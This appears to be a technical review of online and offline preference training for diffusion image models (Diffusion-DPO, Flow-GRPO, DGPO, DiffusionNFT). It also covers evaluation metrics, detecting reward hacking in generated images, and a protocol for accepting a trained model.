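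Fresh samples can also show behaviour that was absent at the start. Rho and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift an object over an obstacle, but its lifts reached only 10.7 cm. A user who sees only low lifts cannot mark a high one as preferred. They therefore collected 50 attempts, retrained the robot's policy on the ones selected as best, and repeated the cycle. After three rounds, the lifts reached 19.8 cm. In simulation, however, more aggressive steering lowered the rate of completed tasks by 20% to 30%.

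### Repeating pairwise training

The smallest change to Diffusion-DPO is to run it in rounds. The current model generates images, people or a reward model choose between them, and the model trains on the new pairs with the usual loss. The trained model then generates the images for the next round and serves as its reference model. Kai Yang and colleagues introduced an early online method, D3PO, in 2023. It applies the DPO loss to the denoising steps that the sampler actually took, and gives each step the same label as the finished image.

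Renewing the reference model changes what β means. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the model's distribution by exp(r/β), so after K rounds

p_K(x | c) ∝ p_0(x | c) exp(K r(c, x)/β)

This is the optimal model for a penalty strength of β/K. In the first section's example, the original model made the striking picture 10% of the time. With β = 1, that share rises to 23% after one round, then to 45%, 69% and 86% after the next three. Four rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.25. Extra rounds are useful because each one brings labels for images that used to be rare. But the penalty limits drift only within each round, so the number of rounds needs to be chosen as carefully as β.

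Sampling adds a lot of computation. Generating two images in ten steps takes 20 evaluations, or 40 with classifier-free guidance. The Diffusion-DPO update takes the equivalent of 8, if an evaluation with gradients again counts as three. Using each pair for five updates would cut the total per update without guidance from 28 to 12, but some updates would then use images from a slightly older version of the model.

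### Denoising steps as actions

Reinforcement learning treats the whole denoising chain as a series of decisions. In the formulation that Ma and colleagues describe, the model sees a noisy image, and its action is to draw the next, slightly cleaner one. Only the finished image earns a reward. The policy gradient is

∇E[r] = E[r · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

Every denoising step used to generate an image gets the same credit, even if it contributed nothing. Averaging over many images gradually separates the useful steps from the rest.

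DDPO (Black and colleagues, 2023) follows this gradient without a KL penalty. DPOK (Ying Fan and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty on the divergence between whole denoising paths. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leaving out the penalty makes large-scale training unstable, and that the path penalty gives weaker results.

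The path penalty also prevents training from reaching p* exactly, unless the starting noise has no influence on the finished image. The ideal distribution over paths would start more often from noise that tends to lead to good images, but the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same normal distribution.

### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

In May 2025, two groups adapted GRPO to flow-matching models. Jie Liu and colleagues introduced Flow-GRPO, and Zeyue Xue and colleagues introduced DanceGRPO, which they applied to both images and video. Many earlier policy-gradient methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead generates a group of images for each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the prediction when calculating each image's advantage.

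The released Flow-GRPO models used groups of 24 images and ten denoising steps per image. For each step, the program computes how much more probable the step has become since the images were generated:

ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

Training then maximises the average, over images and steps, of

min(ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β KL

where A is the image's advantage and ε is a small constant here, not the noise. With ε = 0.1, a step towards an above-average image stops contributing once it has become 10% more probable. A step towards a below-average image stops once it has become 10% less probable. The clipping keeps one batch of images from moving the model too far.

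The ratio ρ_t exists only if the steps are random. Flow-GRPO therefore replaces the deterministic flow-matching sampler with an equivalent random one, as *Linear-DPO* does in its derivation. A step of size Δ is

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ v − Δ (h_t²/2t) n + h_t √Δ z

Here v is the predicted velocity, n = x_t + (1 − t)v is the predicted noise, z is fresh normal noise and h_t sets the amount of randomness. The third term removes a little extra noise from the image, and the last term adds the same amount of new noise. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so ρ_t is easy to compute.

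This randomness gives a weak training signal. At the start of an update, the gradient pushes the model's predicted mean in the direction A · z, towards the random noise that happened to come before a good image. Most of the thousands of numbers in z had no effect on the reward, so it takes many images to average them out.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares two released Flow-GRPO models, one trained with the KL penalty and one without. On 553 GenEval prompts, the model with the penalty scored 0.91 and the model without it scored 0.92. But the model without the penalty gave every image the same pale background, and it scored more than 0.1 below the original model on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the model with the penalty.

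### Learning from the finished images

DiffusionNFT, which Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues published later in 2025, needs no step probabilities. It adds noise to the finished images, as ordinary diffusion training does, and can therefore generate them with any sampler. It first rescales each image's advantage to a number g between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means average. The loss is

L = g‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − g)‖v⁻ − u‖²

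where u is the true velocity. The mixtures v⁺ and v⁻ lie on either side of the old model's prediction v_old, as in FlowCPO, a later method that applies them to fixed pairs. Expanding the squares shows what the loss does. Up to a constant,

L = b²‖v_θ − v_old‖² − 2b(2g − 1)(v_θ − v_old) · (u − v_old)

For a single noised image, the minimum lies at

v_θ = v_old + (2g − 1)(u − v_old)/b

Training therefore moves the prediction towards the velocity of a good image and away from that of a poor one. For an average image, it keeps the prediction where it was. All these targets are finite, as in FlowCPO.

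A simpler option, which CRAFT also uses, is supervised fine-tuning on the best of many generated images. Anil and colleagues show that this selection already contains a KL penalty on the images themselves, even though nobody has to compute their likelihood. If one keeps the best of M images, the selected images follow

p(x | c) ∝ p_ref(x | c) F(r(c, x))^(M−1)

where F(r) is the share of the reference model's images with a reward below r. This is the optimal model p* for a reward of β(M − 1) log F(r). A larger M therefore works like a smaller β. They also tested a version that trains only the high-noise steps and leaves the rest to the original model. With Stable Diffusion 2, it beat policy-gradient methods on VQAScore and improved on the original model by 8.8%.

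### DGPO

Direct Group Preference Optimization (DGPO) is the method in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization*. It generates a group of images with a deterministic sampler, scores them and splits them into those above the group's average and the rest. Each image's weight is the size of its advantage, and the loss is

L = −log σ(β[Σ_{above} |A_i| s_i − Σ_{below} |A_i| s_i])

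The advantages in the lower group are negative or zero, so the expression in square brackets equals Σ A_i s_i, and the split does not change the calculation. DGPO applies a log-sigmoid to the weighted sum from GPO. For two images with different rewards, the standardised advantages are +1 and −1, and the loss becomes the Diffusion-DPO loss.

The log-sigmoid gives the whole group one gradient weight, 1 − p. Once the weighted sum is large, all the images stop contributing to the gradient, even if the model still orders some of them wrongly. With a loss over separate pairs, the wrongly ordered images would still contribute.

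DGPO generates its training images in only ten steps, which leaves them slightly blurred. It skips the lowest noise levels during training so that the model doesn't learn this blur. When training included those levels, text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the images looked much worse.

The reported results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are strong:

| Trained for | Original model | Flow-GRPO | DGPO |
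|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.89 |

DGPO trained nearly 30 times faster than Flow-GRPO on GenEval and about 20 times faster overall, partly because it needs fewer network evaluations per image. Flow-GRPO needs ten to sample, ten with gradients to train on every step and ten from the reference model, roughly equivalent to 50 plain evaluations. DGPO needs ten to sample and the equivalent of about four to train on one timestep, or 14 in total. This accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and the remaining factor of about eight on GenEval must come from learning more per image or from differences in settings.

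DPO can train on lists as well as pairs, because the prompt's constant Z(c) also cancels in the Plackett–Luce loss, for lists of any length, and in GDRO's loss, which uses the reward gaps too. The case for DGPO includes a claim that DPO can train only on pairs because Z(c) would not otherwise cancel, but this is true only of the pairwise formula.

DGPO beat Diffusion-DPO at text rendering, with both fresh and stored images. But DGPO uses a scored group and Diffusion-DPO an unscored pair, so the benefit could come from the scores or from the extra images. Training with the Plackett–Luce loss on the same groups would help to separate the two effects.

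### Which design choices matter

In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They estimated the likelihood either from the recorded denoising steps, as Flow-GRPO does, or from denoising errors on the finished image. Their plain policy gradient has no clipping and does not divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

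| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Recorded steps | Random | 0.92 |
| Plain policy gradient | Recorded steps | Random, with guidance | 0.95 |
| Plain policy gradient | Denoising errors | Random | 0.90 |
| Plain policy gradient | Denoising errors | Deterministic | 0.96 |
| GRPO | Denoising errors | Deterministic | 0.94 |

Two other losses reached 0.96 with denoising errors and the deterministic sampler, so the form of the loss mattered little. Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate matters most. Their timings suggest that much of the estimate's benefit comes from the sampler it allows. Using denoising errors made training 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO when the sampler was random and 4.68 times faster when it was deterministic. The deterministic sampler needed ten steps to produce usable images, compared with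 about 40 for the random one.

The best version reached 0.95 on GenEval in about 90 GPU-hours, half as many as DiffusionNFT needed. Using one timestep per image worked as well as averaging over the whole range, whereas more draws helped in the LLaDA experiments. Timestep weights that follow the exact path likelihood performed worse than simpler ones.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* why methods based on finished images learn faster. They prove that Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT estimate the same gradient, but Flow-GRPO does so through the sampler's random noise. In measurements on four prompts, its estimate had 13.8 times the variance of one based on the finished image.

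Despite its lower variance, the new estimate became unstable and training failed with the timestep weights from the derivation, but it learned much faster than the original with weights that keep the update's size bounded at every noise level. The best settings put more of the reward-driven update at high noise and more of the restraint at low noise. A further method, which averages the estimate over the whole group, cut the variance by another 67.5%, but adding it to DiffusionNFT without changing the weights lowered the reward.

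Published speed-ups are hard to combine because each study runs its own baselines. Choi and colleagues also measure from a GenEval score of 0.24, which the original model gets without guidance, while DGPO's starting score of 0.63 was measured with guidance.

The clearest disagreement is over guidance. Choi and colleagues recommend leaving it out, which halves the compute needed for sampling and did not hurt their automatic scores. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, found that training without guidance raised the reward, but the model gradually lost artistic styles and the ability to depict well-known people. Using guidance both to generate images and to compute the loss made the model collapse, so they settled on using it only to generate images. GenEval does not test styles or depictions of well-known people, so Choi and colleagues might not have noticed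 such a loss.

### What developers report using

Developers of image models have often combined offline and online training. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (August 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on a relatively large scale, then a small amount of GRPO for refinement. One reason it gives for using more DPO than GRPO is that DPO needs less compute. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar order, with about 500 steps of GRPO after DPO. Its GRPO stage penalises KL divergence from the DPO model, which preserves what the model learned during DPO.

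Reinforcement learning has a much larger role in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, from June 2026. Its developers trained one model to generate images and another to edit them, using several reward models for each. They call the method GRPO-based, but a deterministic 40-step sampler generates the images, so the loss is probably closer to DiffusionNFT's than to Flow-GRPO's.

Before training, they generated a group of images for every prompt and dropped prompts whose images all received similar rewards. They also trained mainly at high noise, because using all 40 timesteps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. They compared reward models trained on human scores from 1 to 5 with ones trained on pairwise choices, and preferred the images that resulted from the scores. Their annotators followed different instructions for the two tasks, so the format of the labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

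The final stage merges the two trained models into one. A student model generates images, and at each noisy image along the way it learns to match the velocity that the relevant teacher predicts:

L = Σ_n ‖v_student(x_{t_n}) − v_teacher(x_{t_n})‖²

The student thus learns to correct its own errors, for the same reason that preference training benefits from fresh images. In a public arena where users vote between anonymous images, the model's rating rose from 1115 to 1193 for generation and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. These gains imply that the new model would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the old one for generation and 63% for editing.

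Less information is public about video models. Ma and colleagues list MovieGen, HunyuanVideo, StepVideo, Cosmos and Wan among the large models whose developers used DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the list does not separate offline from online training.

### When fresh samples repay their cost

A simple alternative to online training is to generate several images with the original model and keep the one with the highest reward. Zhang and Liu measured how many images this takes to match a single image from the Flow-GRPO model. They counted an image as correct only if it met every part of the prompt, with exactly the right number of objects.

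| Skill | Original, one image | Original, best of 32 | Flow-GRPO, one image | Original images needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Colours on the right objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 8 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | More than 128 |

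Choosing the best of eight images recovered 90% of the gain from training on the first five skills but only 41% on position. On 31 of the position prompts, the original model failed in all 32 attempts, yet the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. Groups of images generated for such prompts contain no correct arrangement to learn from. Zhang and Liu attribute the improvement to successes on other prompts, because the same weights handle "left of" for every pair of objects, but they did not measure the gradients that would confirm this. The detector that judged these images also supplied the training reward, so its errors affect both approaches.

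Online training therefore helps most with tasks that the model usually fails but sometimes gets right. It also requires enough generated images. In Zhang and Liu's runs on position prompts, after 26,000 generated images, one sample from the trained model was only as useful as two or three from the original. After 78,000, the success rate had risen from 17% to 53% for objects that appeared in training, and from 17% to 40% for pairs of objects that did not.

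For the other skills, whether training saves compute overall depends on how many images people will request. If training takes 90 GPU-hours, each image takes two GPU-seconds, and the trained model avoids generating seven extra images per request, training saves more compute than it uses after about 23,000 requests. A public service could reach that number quickly, but a small project might never reach it. If training ran at Flow-GRPO's speed, it would take about 106,000 requests.

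These calculations assume an automatic reward. With its released settings, Flow-GRPO generates 1,152 images per training round. Suppose people compared these images in pairs, at five cents per comparison. Even if they judged each image only once, labelling would cost about $29 a round, and training would have to wait for their labels. With human judges, a few large rounds of pairwise training are more practical than a continuous loop.

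## Judging the trained model and detecting reward hacking

Preference training nearly always raises the score it trains on. To check whether the images have also improved, researchers use average reward scores, win rates against the original model, composition benchmarks such as GenEval, and comparisons by people. The automatic tests can all show an improvement when people would see none.

### What the usual tests measure

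Computing an average reward score takes only one evaluation of the reward model per image. Because of how PickScore is trained, the difference between two images' scores also roughly predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gain of 0.34 means people should choose the new image σ(0.34) = 58% of the time. The commonly used aesthetic score can't be interpreted this way, and it ignores the prompt.

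A win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's image scores higher than the original model's. It can be above 50% even when the average score falls. For example, if training raises the score by 0.1 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other 40%, the win rate is 60% but the average falls by 0.06. Jiang and colleagues use the win rate as their main measure because they consider it more robust than the score itself. But it doesn't measure the size of each gain, so slightly brighter colours in every image could produce a very high win rate.

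Composition tests check whether an image matches specific parts of the prompt. *GenEval* (2023) argues that preference scores merge aesthetics, realism and prompt following into one number. Its test instead uses an object detector to identify the exact errors in each image. *TIFA* (2023) covers more kinds of request by having a language model write questions about the prompt and a second model answer them from the image. Its benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions.

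These tests depend on the models that do the checking. *DynEval* (2026) shows cases where GenEval's detector limits what the benchmark can judge and where TIFA and DPG-Bench misjudge an image's content. The cases come from the developers of a competing evaluator, so they don't show how common such errors are. GenEval and TIFA also barely measure how good a picture looks.

Human comparisons are the most direct test, but they can miss problems too. Raters may like strong colours for their own sake, at least at first glance. And someone who sees only one image from each model can't tell whether the trained model's images all look alike.

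### Scores that disagree

In their LAIR experiments, Wang and colleagues scored several SDXL models on PartiPrompts, with five images per prompt and the same random seeds for every model:

| Model | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 5.809 | 22.425 | 0.2843 | 0.356 | 0.776 |
| MaPO | 5.957 | 22.399 | 0.2861 | 0.354 | 0.873 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.824 | 22.693 | 0.2894 | 0.365 | 1.066 |
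| InPO | 5.872 | 22.723 | 0.2908 | 0.359 | 1.045 |
| LAIR | 5.845 | 22.765 | 0.2920 | 0.366 | 1.104 |

MaPO, which trains without a reference model, has the best aesthetic score of the five models, but its PickScore and CLIP score are slightly below those of the original model. The PickScore difference of 0.026 is negligible, since it corresponds to a predicted 49% chance that people would choose MaPO's image over the original model's. Someone who looked only at the aesthetic score would pick MaPO, even though LAIR has the best results on the other four scores.

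The disagreement is larger in image editing. On 1,000 editing examples, MaPO beat SDXL 88% of the time on the aesthetic score but only 35% on CLIP. Jiang and colleagues found a similar split for SPO, which labels each denoising step separately. SPO beat SDXL on 89% of Pick-a-Pic prompts according to PickScore and on 33% according to CLIP. CLIP predicts people's choices poorly, so a low CLIP score doesn't prove that prompt following got worse, but it is a good reason to check with a composition test.

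### Guidance can imitate an improvement

Stronger classifier-free guidance raises many of these scores without any training. *Guidance Matters* (2026) gives the example of an astronaut on a horse, generated by an unmodified SDXL. Raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 increased the HPSv2 score from 31.45 to 32.60, even though the image quality started to degrade. Over many prompts, stronger guidance also raised the ImageReward and CLIP scores, but not PickScore or the aesthetic score.

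The guidance scale also affects GenEval scores. SDXL scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and 59.6% at 14.1. This 3.8-point gain is larger than the 2.2-point difference between Diffusion-DPO and the original SDXL in the LAIR experiments. SDXL scored only 56.5% at a scale of 16.1, so part of the variation is probably chance.

To allow for this effect, *Guidance Matters* computes an effective guidance scale. Let Δ be the original model's noise prediction with the prompt minus its prediction without it, ε_∅. If another method predicts the noise ε*, its effective scale is

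ω_e = (ε* − ε_∅) · Δ / ‖Δ‖²

averaged over the sampling steps. The fair opponent is then the original model with its guidance set to ω_e. The paper applied this test to eight methods that modify the sampler. One of them, CFG++, beat ordinary SDXL on HPSv2 for 83% of prompts from the HPD dataset, but for only 66% once SDXL used the matching scale. Another method, which the researchers had designed to exploit the bias, fell from 67% to 47%.

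Preference training may also strengthen the prompt's influence, so the same check makes sense for a trained model. A simpler version is to run both models at several guidance scales and compare their best results.

### Finding an independent judge

A reward model used in training is a poor measure of the result. For example, LAIR's high PickScore mainly shows that the training worked as intended, because PickScore was also used to label the training images.

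Diffusion-DPO and PickScore have a less obvious overlap, since both were trained on Pick-a-Pic. If users there tended to choose pretty images over ones that matched the prompt, the image generator and its judge would both have learned that tendency. Judges can also share a base network. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned from CLIP, and the common aesthetic model uses CLIP's features, whereas ImageReward is built on BLIP.

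A scoring model that was not used in training can still fail to detect reward hacking. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, and its images tended to become oversaturated. On UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks between one and five specified points for each of 600 prompts, the model's overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and its score for following the requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2. Yet three scores that were not used in training all rose: PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20.

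Yan and Cheng (2026) explain in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* that an automatic evaluator may share the assumptions behind the training objective, so scores on both can improve without any benefit to users. A held-out judge should therefore differ from the reward in how it measures quality, as well as in its training data. If the reward is a preference score, a question-answering test is a good choice. If the reward is an object detector, the judge should assess the whole image's appearance.

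*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses two vision-language models as judges, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, which answer the same questions about each image. Using two judges guards against one model's mistakes, but both will miss anything the questions leave out.

The team also has to avoid using the held-out judge for any decision during training. If they use it to filter the data or pick the best checkpoint, the final model will have been selected partly because of that judge's errors.

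### What reward hacking looks like

*GARDO* defines a hackable reward as one that a model can maximise while its true quality falls below the reference model's. *PAST* (2026) lists distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns among the symptoms of reward hacking. The symptoms depend on what the reward measures.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on Janus-Pro. This model generates images piece by piece instead of by diffusion, but developers also use these rewards for diffusion models. Training with HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score, but the images were vivid and oversaturated and matched the content of prompts less well. When trained with an object detector as the reward, the model drew the requested objects more reliably, but the scenes were simpler and less varied, and its aesthetic and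 preference scores fell.

Every reward they tried also left structural errors, such as duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head. To see why, they built 202 pairs in which people had marked one image as free of such errors and the other as flawed. With ties counted as half, ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, HPSv2 in 53% and the aesthetic score in only 42%. HPSv2 therefore provides almost no training signal against these errors.

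The harm a reward does can depend on how good the model already is. GPT-4o rated images from two Janus-Pro models before and after training with HPSv2 as the reward. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the ratings for prompt consistency, realism and aesthetics all improved. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42.

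### Reward against diversity

*GARDO* measures diversity by turning each image into a feature vector f and averaging the distance between images for the same prompt:

D = average over pairs of (1 − cos(f_i, f_j))

The measure is zero when all the images have the same features. The experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. HPSv3, a newer preference model, and PickScore took no part in the training:

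| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty, rewards only centred | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.01, rewards only centred | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the model's GenEval score was nearly perfect, but its diversity fell by 29% and both held-out scores also dropped. The images had noise and blurred backgrounds, which an object detector can tolerate.

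Diversity can also fall when the reward is perfect. In the first section's example of striking and dull pictures, two random images differ 18% of the time under the original model, but less than 0.1% of the time under the optimal model at β = 0.1. This loss matters little to someone who wants one good picture, but it removes most of the model's value for someone looking for ideas.

A high diversity score can also be misleading, because broken images can differ greatly from one another. The score is useful only alongside a measure of quality.

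### How well the defences work

Early stopping takes no extra computation, but deciding when to stop requires a measure other than the training reward. In Hong and colleagues' run with HPSv2, the other scores collapsed soon after 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps. Stopping earlier would have avoided the collapse, but not the conflict between colourful images and faithful ones, which was already visible by then.

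Jiang and colleagues found a related effect in offline training. Their method keeps both the original model and the preference-trained one, and exaggerates the difference between them during sampling:

ε = ε_ref + w(ε_trained − ε_ref)

Automatic scores rose until w reached about 6 and then fell. They fell less for models with fewer training steps, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to early stopping. Users can also adjust w after training to weaken a change that went too far. However, using two models doubles the computation for each image unless they are distilled into one.

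Combining rewards helps when their flaws bias the model in different directions. For the larger Janus-Pro, adding the object detector to HPSv2 raised realism from 0.47 to 0.57 and consistency from 0.42 to 0.48, both above the original model's scores. On FLUX.1-dev, adding CLIP to HPSv2 raised the UniGenBench score from 58.8 to 61.8, just above the original 61.3, but some of the oversaturation remained.

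Combining rewards can't correct a flaw they all share, such as failing to penalise misshapen limbs. Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for images without such errors, using a vision-language model whose instructions were tuned on about 200 labelled images. With this reward and HPSv2, the larger model's realism reached 0.66, although its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Finding and adding a missing criterion may help more than averaging several similar preference scores.

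A KL penalty protects against flaws in the reward that nobody has identified. In the table above, the two runs with centred rewards differ only in the penalty. It kept diversity almost at the original level and raised HPSv3 from 6.91 to 10.17, but GenEval was 0.81 with the penalty and 0.94 without it. Part of this gap is due to slower training, since Zhang and Liu measured 0.91 for a released Flow-GRPO model trained with a penalty. In a counting task, accuracy after 2,000 training steps was 0.77 without a penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01 and 0.41 with a penalty of 0.04.

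*GARDO* applies the penalty only to suspicious images, about 10% of each batch. It compares an image's rank under the training reward with its average rank under ImageReward and an aesthetic model. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 35% on average under the other two has a suspicion score of 0.60. The method also resets the reference model periodically and gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. This combination matched the GenEval score of the run without a penalty and raised diversity above the original level. The HPSv3 score still ended slightly below the original model's, so the protection was incomplete. ImageReward and the aesthetic score can't serve as independent checks here, because the method uses them to choose which images to penalise.

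Leaving out the division by the standard deviation had a much smaller effect, raising HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91 in this experiment. It is a useful adjustment but a weak defence against reward hacking on its own.

Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO uses win rates from pairwise comparisons as the reward. It raised FLUX.1-dev's UniGenBench score to 69.5, against 63.6 with scores from UnifiedReward as the reward, and avoided the dark style that those scores had produced. But the comparisons came from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, so the change of judge may have contributed to the better result as well as the change of format. Comparisons also take more computation, because a group of 8 images has 28 pairs and a group of 24 has 276. Like scores, comparisons can't correct a judge's consistent bias.

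A moderate KL penalty and an independent judge are the best starting point for most projects. Extra rewards are worth adding once someone has found a specific fault by looking at the images.

### Offline and online exposure

Online training is more exposed to errors in the reward than offline training. When the model generates an image that the reward model wrongly scores highly, the update makes similar images more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis that backpropagating through the reward model is even riskier, because the gradient shows directly which changes raise the score.

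Offline training can't search for the reward model's errors in this way, because its images and labels are fixed. If the reward model overrates a kind of image that isn't in the dataset, the error has no effect. Errors on images in the dataset still affect the labels, and the diffusion model can still drift towards distorted images through likelihood displacement.

The warning signs also differ between offline and online training. In Fu and colleagues' offline run, PickScore and HPSv2 levelled off or declined as the images deteriorated, so an ordinary reward model could be used to detect the problem. In online training, the reward being maximised may keep rising while the images get worse. Online training in rounds with fresh human choices is safer, because people can reject a new fault as soon as it appears.

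The public models fit this pattern. SPO, which trains on fresh samples, has a much wider gap between its PickScore and CLIP win rates (89% and 33%) than Diffusion-DPO, which uses a fixed dataset (72% and 62%). But the two methods also use different labels and losses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training.

### Accepting or rejecting a trained model

A team can settle the following test before training starts, so that the results don't influence the rules:

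1. Choose about 800 prompts that play no part in training, and fix the random seeds, sampler and number of steps. Include styles and subjects that the original model already handles well. Generate four images per prompt with each model, and give the original model its best guidance scale.
2. Score all the images with the held-out judge and a composition test. Report averages and win rates, and look at the prompts with the largest declines. Reject the model if either test shows a clear overall decline.
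3. Compute D for each prompt and average the results, with the same guidance scale for both models. Set a limit on the acceptable loss. A limit of 10% would have rejected both of *GARDO*'s runs without a penalty and accepted the run with one.
4. Check for habits that no prompt requested. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about unrequested styles in every image. A person can also look through a page of images from unrelated prompts for a repeated background or colour.
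5. Show people one image from each model for the same prompt and seed, with the model names hidden and the left–right order random. Ask which image they prefer overall and which follows the prompt better, and allow ties.

The human comparison needs enough answers to detect a modest improvement. Suppose people really prefer the trained model 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons must be

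n = [1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 783

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. For a 90% chance, 1.282 replaces 0.842 and n rises to 1,047. If a fifth of the answers are ties and the analysis excludes them, 783 usable answers require about 979 comparisons.

Answers about the same pair of images are not independent. With three raters per pair and a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, the study needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many answers, or about 1,253 answers on 418 pairs. Using a new prompt for each answer is therefore more efficient, provided no single rater supplies a large share of the answers.

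With 783 usable answers, the trained model passes if it wins at least 419, or 53.5%. A lower result doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because a study of this size would usually miss a true preference of 52%.
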